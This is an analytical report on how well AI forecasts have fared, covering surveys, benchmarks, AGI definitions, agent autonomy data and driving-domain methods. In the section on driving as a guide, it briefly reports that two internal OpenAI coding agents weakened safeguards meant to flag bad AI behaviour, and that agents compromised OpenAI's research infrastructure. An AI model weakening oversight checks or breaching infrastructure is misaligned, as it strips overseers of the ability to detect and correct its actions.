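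The later dates are also less reliable than they look. Half the participants gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A date 93 years away is well beyond the last of those years, so it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The 10% dates need less extrapolation, and in 2023 they were only ten years apart.

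A clearer definition would not have removed every effect of wording. On the question about every task, two groups read the same definition, but people given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance in 17 years, while people given fixed years expected it in 34.

A writer could cite the same survey to say that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people by 2047 or by 2116. When a threshold is broad, each participant has to decide what "every" includes, and those decisions can change the forecast more than any recent change in AI has.

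### The named tasks

Each participant also forecast four tasks from a list of 39, which gave about 250 forecasts per task. The tasks range from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and many of the descriptions are specific. One, for example, is to build a website that takes payments securely, from a set of specifications and with no further help from people.

Forecasts for named tasks moved less between surveys than broad forecasts did, but the difference is much smaller when measured as a share of the remaining wait. From 2022 to 2023, the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the dates for AI doing every task and every occupation moved 13 and 48 years earlier. Those dates were further away, so they had more room to move. The remaining wait fell by about a third in both broad forecasts. Most of the named tasks were less than ten years away, so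 one year was probably a little more than a tenth of the wait.

Forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong, and these forecasts are hard to score. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. We can tell that a forecast was too late if a laboratory does the task before the predicted date, but we can rarely prove that a forecast was too early, because we would have to show that no laboratory could have done the task. Also, only three years have passed, so if researchers expected a task to become feasible in 2040, the only error that could have appeared yet is that they were too pessimistic.

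The forecasts about mathematics were far too late. In 2023 the researchers gave even odds that AI could install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, routinely prove theorems worthy of a top journal within 22, and solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27, or by about 2050. In November 2026, when electricians were still wiring houses, a proof made with AI settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

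The survey's wording requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", so a strict judge would need to know what the people involved contributed. A later question avoids most of that difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60% by 2040. It happened 14 months after Wave 2 closed, at least 13 years before the deadline. The forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, which doesn't reflect how early the event occurred.

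Even when a forecast names a specific task, it can be hard to judge whether it came true. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast its author made that January, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems and the author considered the forecast wrong, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous.

Specialists can also misjudge what AI can already do. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs by 2025, but according to a comment in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, it probably already could.

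### Benchmarks and the olympiad

Benchmark forecasts are easier to score because the results are published as numbers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged a prize contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compared their forecasts for mid-2022 with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13% and the best model got 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. They overestimated the score for recognising images altered to fool the model, expecting 70% when the result was 67%.

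A larger tournament had much the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions. The first 38 have known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
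|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils, marked out of 42. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35, which met the standard for a gold medal. The forecasting question was unusually clear, with a fixed date, public problems and an established marking scheme, but the superforecasters' answer had a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the experts' answer scored 0.84.

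The forecasts on all four AI questions missed in the same direction, and Steinhardt's forecasters had made the same mistake about two of the same tests a year earlier. These repeated misses are stronger evidence of systematic error than a single miss would be, since an event with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happens.

The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. These questions were as exact as the ones about AI. One difference may be that a laboratory has to reach a test score only once, while hydrogen gets cheaper and carbon capture grows only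 if companies pay for many large plants.

### Scores and sales one year ahead

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey in the winter of 2024–25 that asked people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports that 421 people responded. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised several of the scores that respondents used as starting points.

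Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the median forecasts and the outcomes. The last column of this table divides the actual change by the change the median forecaster expected, so 1 is a perfect forecast and a higher number means forecasters expected too little change.

| Question | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
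| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

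Respondents predicted test scores more accurately than revenue or public opinion. Their forecasts were too low for revenue and too high for public concern, so the survey doesn't support a rule that AI use always lags behind expectations. Two questions would be weak evidence for any rule. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which was some months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the true figure gives only $19.2 billion.

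Some errors in the benchmark forecasts had little to do with AI's abilities. Several respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected what companies would disclose as well as what models could do. Others correctly reasoned that companies train hard for SWE-bench Verified because it is prominent, but their forecasts were still too high.

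The survey also included four questions about risk levels. OpenAI rated its own models' risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical, so the company being judged assigned the level, as with the driving levels. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, and the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Nobody could score the fourth forecast, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

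Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did but were about equally accurate, so the date someone gave for a broad threshold was a poor guide to how well they would predict a named test. Even this half underestimated the revenue.

Bold public predictions about work have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction of gold at the olympiad came true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-getting predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. Some also failed to specify a domain. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the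 code at the leading AI laboratories, so a forecast limited to code there, with a later date, might have come true.

### When a trend beat the experts

Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did no better than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules benefited from the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

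AI's own forecasting ability is a better example, because there the domain experts were forecasters. In Alexander (2026), *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, had argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, takes that back, and reports the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement in July that AI had probably drawn level with skilled forecasters on its benchmark. (de Neufville has since begun working with a company that builds AI forecasters.)

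In another contest with a similar result, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the 2026 contest, so "AI matches the best forecasters" could hold for teams without holding for individual forecasters.

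But a forecast based on a trend depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 3.4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could already manage when the survey opened. That median almost exactly matches the 2019 to 2025 pace of doubling every seven months. The more recent pace of doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase the experts expected over eight months had therefore occurred within 18 days of the survey's opening.

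The same experts didn't expect AI to reach eight-hour tasks until 2030. Together with their forecast for 2026, that implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years, far longer than any METR has measured. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2028. On the evidence so far, extrapolating the measured trend would have been more accurate, though extrapolation can't rule out the trend flattening next year.

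Cotra chose a growth trend more carefully, but the forecast was still too low. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at 50% success by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours, but by early March that already looked too conservative. In November, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a harder set of tasks.

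Using a trend to forecast a broader milestone requires another judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will fully automate coding by estimating how long a horizon that would require. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters cut this requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks after being impressed by a new model. With a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

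### Exact questions and accurate answers

A precise question makes a forecast easier to check but may do little to make it accurate, as the olympiad forecasts show. The median forecast for FrontierMath, which was also an exact question about mathematics, missed by less than one percentage point. But those forecasters were looking one year ahead, and some answered after o3 had shown what reasoning models could do. The olympiad forecasts came from different people, who were looking three years ahead before ChatGPT was released. Lead time could easily explain the whole difference in accuracy, and neither group forecast a vaguer version of its question for comparison.

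A proper test of which wording produces better forecasts would need both randomly assigned wording and a known outcome. Grace and colleagues varied the wording at random, but neither of the broad thresholds they asked about has been reached, so nobody can say which wording produced the more accurate date. The tournaments have outcomes, but their organizers did not ask some participants about the olympiad and others about "expert-level mathematics".

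Naming the task at least lets forecasters find out sooner that they are wrong. LEAP's experts could see within weeks that their forecast of 3.4 hours was probably too low. Someone who expects every occupation to be automated in 2116 will get no such early correction. If people learn from their scores, exact questions could improve later forecasts, even if they don't improve the first one. Steinhardt's results hardly suggest that this happens automatically, since forecasters in the following year's tournament again underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

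A list of named tasks can also omit important ones. The 2023 list included five games and a robot that runs five kilometres, but no task for running a company's computer systems or settling its insurance claims. Someone who forecast all 39 tasks perfectly would still have needed a separate theory to predict which jobs would change.

### Dated forecasts of AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In September 2026, Legg still put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times interview. On 25 November, Legg raised the estimate to a provisional 65% for "before 2028", according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

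Legg and several other people and groups have given a date or a probability for AGI, but they mean quite different things by the term.

| Forecast | What has to happen | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026: 65% before 2028 | An AI agent can do the cognitive tasks that most people can | No named test or judge |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026: within two to three years | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Perhaps Hassabis's "Einstein Test" |
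| LEAP experts, spring 2026: 2050, if it happens this century | AI outdoes most professionals at nearly all desk work, at a limited cost | A majority of the panel |
| 2022 tournament: 1% (superforecasters) or 9% (experts) by 2030 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Bostrom |

Legg's threshold, "minimal AGI", is the lowest in the table. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* distinguishes it from "full AGI", which would also cover devising new scientific theories or composing symphonies, and which Legg expected three to six years later. Settling the 65% forecast would require choosing a list of ordinary cognitive tasks, testing a sample of ordinary people on them, and deciding how many tasks an AI could fail and still qualify. Google DeepMind's own framework of ten faculties comes close, because it would compare AI with a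 representative sample of adults. However, the framework has no pass mark, and Legg has not promised to accept one. A natural choice would be to require AI to beat the median adult on all ten faculties by 31 December 2027. The deadlines "by 2028" and "before 2028" could also differ by a year, depending on whether "by 2028" includes 2028 itself.

If somebody did settle it, the move from 50% to 65% would pay off only if the event was likely enough. If the true chance is q, a forecast of 65% has an expected Brier score of

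0.1225q + 0.4225(1 − q) = 0.4225 − 0.3q,

which beats the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% only when q is above 57.5%.

Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, sets a more demanding standard for AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a proposal to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did. Anyone could recognise success, but the test would measure only one kind of scientific genius. A system might pass it and still be very bad at planning a holiday, or fail it and still be able to do every office job. Hassabis and Legg could therefore both be right about their dates and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

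Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, citing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as evidence. 凤凰网 reports that Legg rejected this and doubted that the model met even OpenAI's own definition. More information about Astra might not settle the disagreement, because the definition depends on "most" economically valuable work and nobody has agreed how to count it.

LEAP's much more careful definition requires an AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as the person. It uses professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as workers get better AI tools. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it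 happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050.

Headlines tend to quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the medians gives a rough unconditional estimate of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, which leaves a 60% chance that AGI arrives after 2050 or never. Legg's 65% is much higher, partly because his definition is less demanding. An AI that matched a typical adult at ordinary tasks would meet it but fall far short of a top professional in every occupation. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisation who use the same data and definition still reach very different dates.

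LEAP's summary uses two different thresholds. The main text uses the 90th percentile, but a footnote says that AGI means beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar. Because the panel also acts as judge, each forecaster has to predict what a few hundred colleagues will believe as well as what AI will do. The tournament's question about Bostrom is clear but poses a similar difficulty, since forecasters have to predict what he will believe.

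Readers can easily mistake a forecast of how many panelists will choose a scenario for the probability of that scenario. *Introducing LEAP* first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any software engineer. A reader objected that the panelists had been predicting what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030, and the organisers later corrected the report. The two numbers can differ widely, because every panelist could expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and still be almost certain that most would choose something else.

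## What AI agents are trusted to do alone

An AI agent's test scores show what it can do, but people may let it do much less without supervision. The companies that sell agents can partly measure how much people let them do alone, because their records show how long an agent works, when it asks for help and when somebody interrupts it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers complete sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. Anthropic couldn't link these calls into complete jobs. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

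### How long agents work unattended

A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026. Whether unattended work appears to be growing therefore depends on the percentile measured. The longest turns then shortened somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users gave the agent smaller jobs.

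Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its better argument is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that users were gradually learning to trust the agent, though the curve could also be smooth because users moved to each new model gradually. Anthropic also compares these turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. This argument is much weaker, as Anthropic partly admits, because METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, while Anthropic measured how long the agent worked.

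New users let Claude Code act without asking them to approve each step in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for problems. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust an agent are less likely to use it 750 times. A forecast that agents will work "without human approval" would have to specify whether that includes work a person is watching.

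In the other set of records, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. This overstates software's share of the jobs agents do, because programming takes many calls per job. Anthropic also suggests that trust may grow faster in software because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it.

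About 73% of the calls seemed to have a person involved in some way, which is probably too high because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A job can contain many calls, however. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a job of 100 calls included at least one would be

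1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so the true share is likely to be lower, but it could still be far above 0.8%.

People have since given agents longer tasks in more fields. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Because this share is based on requests, it shows what people were willing to try, not how often the agent succeeded.

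Agents have much less authority where a mistake could take down a live service. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate a fault but change nothing, and two could change the service, within tight limits. Nobody had tested either of those two in a controlled comparison on a live service. The audit covers only published systems, and companies may be running unpublished ones with more authority.

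### One job at OpenAI

Differences within a single occupation can be as large as those between fields. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's own researchers without anyone stepping in. The table also includes a figure from Anthropic that looks similar but measures something else.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 | Share of what |
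|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tasks of 2 to 4 hours completed without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Tasks that researchers delegated |
| OpenAI: tasks of 4 to 8 hours completed without help | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | Tasks that researchers delegated |
| Anthropic: work led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | All AI research and development, weighted by human working time |

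OpenAI's percentages leave out the work researchers kept for themselves, so they can't show how much of the job agents do. Anthropic's figure is closer to measuring that share, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The table doesn't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic.

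The rates also varied widely between kinds of work that someone outside the company might well call "AI engineering". From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

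An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, published in September, describes how the company made such estimates. An AI classifier examined records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI grouped the tasks by this estimate and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out could overstate the agents' success rates, because agents tend to do best on work with a checkable outcome. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' success rates shouldn't be treated as one trend.

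OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated. Suppose they delegated only the two kinds of work above, and agents always succeeded at 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the serving code. If monitoring made up a share m of the tasks, overall success would be

0.79m + 0.25(1 − m) = 0.25 + 0.54m.

Raising m from 0 to 39% would lift overall success from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. That is about the whole reported increase of 23 points. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, and nearly everything else known about 2026's models suggests they did improve. But a smaller shift could easily account for several of the 23 points.

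The two October figures also imply a rough time horizon. If the tasks in the two bands are treated as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively (the midpoints on a doubling scale), fitting METR's curve to both figures gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours for 50% success and 16 minutes for 80%. Naam's comparison puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes, but the horizons Naam infers from benchmark scores are dozens of times as long.

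Part of that gap may exist because some of the tasks were impossible, which is one of the objections Naam discusses. Researchers can ask for things that nobody could do, while testers usually check that their tasks have a solution. If one in five delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80% of the tasks it was given.

People can also rescue a task that an agent would have failed. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. Counting only tasks that agents finished alone would therefore have cut the success rate by more than half. The higher rate is useful for judging agents as assistants, and the lower one for judging them as substitutes for people.

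The researchers' use of agents has grown much faster than the agents' success. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, which fits the monthly doubling that Emberson calculated in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. Spending rose partly because researchers switched to more expensive models, so it would be a poor substitute for success rates in a forecast.

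High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did in August, and people set the research priorities. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on an outside test in which such work remained challenging for the best agents, though the small sample makes the result tentative. Academic scientists also stay involved in difficult work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) used records from 1,819 academic scientists and found that they asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

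### Tests on paid work

Usage records show only the jobs that people chose to delegate. Tests on a fixed list of jobs avoid that problem, but two well-known ones gave very different results in autumn 2025. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and property management. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version, and the best agent's work met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

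The GDPval tasks took experts about seven hours on average and usually end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The model gets the instructions and the necessary files at the start. The freelance projects averaged nearly 30 hours and include animations, architectural drawings and games, which the agents of 2025 handled badly. A client also has to accept the whole project. If a project has ten independent parts and an agent does each one acceptably 70% of the time, the chance that all ten are acceptable is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3%. An agent that looks nearly as good as a professional on single parts could therefore still fail almost every project.

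These scores are also old. By March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 83% on GDPval, and the company has released several stronger models since. A high score still doesn't mean an employer can hand the whole occupation to an AI, because producing documents is only part of a nurse's or a lawyer's job.

Missing context is another reason, and it affects even very short tasks. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asks why people still write their own emails when most take less than an hour and AI can write fluent ones. Ho answers that a good reply often depends on things no file contains, such as a conversation in a corridor or what the sender wants from the relationship. GDPval avoids this difficulty by supplying the relevant files. To do the same, an office would have to record much more of its staff's daily lives, which would create privacy problems.

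### A diagnosis without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to work alone in a specified domain, examining photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it caught about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it.

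The FDA limited the device to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of this eye disease, and to one model of camera. The agency also excluded pregnant patients and people who had already had laser treatment on the retina, among others. The device either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. Its 87% detection rate is more tolerable than it would be in a system that decided on surgery, because most patients would otherwise have had no test that day, and the disease usually advances slowly enough for the next test to catch a miss.

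The updated version of the device that the FDA cleared in 2021 was still for the same disease, the same kind of patient and the same camera. Wider uses came mainly from other companies, each with its own evidence. In 2020 the FDA cleared EyeArt, which also detects disease severe enough to threaten sight, and in 2024 it cleared a rival device that works with a handheld camera. All of these devices are fully autonomous in the sense that no doctor reads the image. A forecast in 2018 that "autonomous AI diagnosis" would soon arrive was already true, but anyone who expected it to spread quickly from the retina to the rest of medicine would have been badly wrong.

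### Is driving a good guide to AI agents?

Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot until 2022, thinks agents will take a long time to become dependable, for much the same reason that self-driving cars have. In talks and interviews in 2025, he recalled a faultless ride in a Google self-driving car more than a decade earlier, when the technology already seemed nearly finished. Each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and beyond, took about the same amount of work, a process Karpathy calls the "march of nines". He expects the same of serious software, where one mistake can expose the private data of millions of people, and speaks of the decade of agents rather than the year of agents.

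Small differences in reliability matter more in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and one failure ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of jobs. At 99.9% a step it completes 90%, and at 99.99% it completes 99%. According to Karpathy, each of these two improvements would take about the same effort. The first adds 53 points to the completion rate and the second only 9, but the second could still be the one that lets the user stop supervising the agent.

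Agents will probably spread faster than self-driving cars, because software is cheap to copy, whereas Waymo had to buy its cars and test them in each new city. The number of Codex users grew fivefold in six months, which means it doubled in under three months on average, while Waymo's weekly rides most recently took 11 months to double. One model also serves both lawyers and programmers, so an improvement can reach many kinds of work on the day of its release. Comparing Codex with Waymo is a little unfair, because a Codex user may check everything the agent does, which a Waymo rider can't do.

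Mistakes are also easier to undo in software, so agents there don't need to be as reliable. A taxi that completed 46% of its trips would be useless, but OpenAI's researchers discard their agents' failures and still value the remaining work. In a hypothetical survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The low share of irreversible actions in Anthropic's records also fits this view.

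But some errors in software are hard to undo because they are hard to notice. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report from October 2026 in which two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Discarding the agents' output doesn't solve the problem if the safeguards that should flag errors are themselves faulty.

An AI system's operational domain can also shrink after a failure, as Waymo's did. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and restored it with many more restrictions. On 7 August it confined its new Astra model to more secure environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week the computing power allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.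 Waymo had no second system to use on freeways when it suspended rides there. Restricting one AI model may therefore slow work less than restricting one driving system, if another model is good enough.

Employers can also rearrange work to suit an agent. *On Jaggedness* argues, like Karpathy, that an agent fails at a sequence of tasks if it is bad at any one of them, but adds that this gives companies a reason to build new sequences from the tasks it does well. Driving companies did something similar when they put shuttles behind barriers and lorries on a single interstate. Redesigning a workflow is usually cheaper than redesigning a road, so this should happen sooner with agents. OpenAI's researchers could already leave an agent to monitor a training run while they wrote the serving code.

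The driving record therefore seems most useful for work where one error does serious harm before anyone can check it. The service-operations audit and the retinal devices both fit that pattern, since permissions were narrow and widened slowly. The driving record is a poor guide to work that people can easily test and discard, where they adopted agents that still failed at more than half of the longer tasks. Programming includes both kinds of work. In January 2026 Karpathy described moving within weeks from writing most of his code by hand to having agents write most of it, but he still advised people to watch the agents closely on any code they cared about.

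## How to write and test a forecast that names its domain

Anyone who forecasts that an AI system will do a job under certain conditions has to write those conditions down. Engineers who build driverless cars already do this, and much of their method works for other kinds of AI.

### How engineers write down a domain

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sets out a checklist for the British Standards Institution, known as PAS 1883. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the car's own speed). Many entries need a number. For rain, the engineer must give the rate in millimetres per hour, along with the period and area of the measurement, because a shower can fall on one street and miss the next.

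One of Khastgir's examples is a checklist that allows motorways, A-roads and B-roads but not minor roads. The car needs at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide, and can't drive on cobbles or gravel. Khastgir then writes out the same domain in sentences and adds an exception that rules out motorways in the rain. The checklist has no place for this exception, because each row covers only one condition. A forecaster who estimated coverage from the checklist alone would count wet motorway trips that the car can't make.

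Another example is a trial of driverless shuttles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The shuttles had to stay off public roads but could share paths with pedestrians and animals, in winds of up to 15 metres per second and rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) drew on this checklist for its standard ISO 34503, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying that standard. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the set of conditions a car will meet where it is deployed. For example, a car designed for dry roads may have to work in a city where it rains. It makes sense to measure coverage as a share of the target domain. ISO warns that no ODD will list everything in the target domain, so engineers need an objective boundary between the two and a way for the car to reach safety when it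 crosses that boundary.

Forecasters also need a rule for unlisted conditions. Khastgir's rule is that a broad term includes everything under it. A company that writes "roundabouts" without qualification has to handle mini-roundabouts and double roundabouts, with or without traffic lights. A forecaster who adopts this rule can't explain away a failure by saying that the forecast excluded double roundabouts.

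A full specification may be too long for a forecast. Betz and colleagues designed their short code for domains partly because they found ISO's version too detailed for comparing systems. In their code, "US | ★ | H+ | NR | v3 | none" means the United States, all kinds of road users, highways including ramps and roadworks, day or night in wet but not freezing weather, speeds below 60 km/h, and no other requirements. The code fits in a forecast's title, but it doesn't include an acceptable crash rate or a number of trips.

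### The same method for an AI task

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the ODD to AI in general to assess risks, not to make forecasts. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every possible use at once, just as aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. Khlaaf's categories include the application, the people involved, the data and interfaces, and the assets at stake. In one example, a program that classifies skin cancer may miss more cases in patients with darker skin if its training images included too few such patients. A forecast about "AI that diagnoses skin cancer" should therefore specify the patients.

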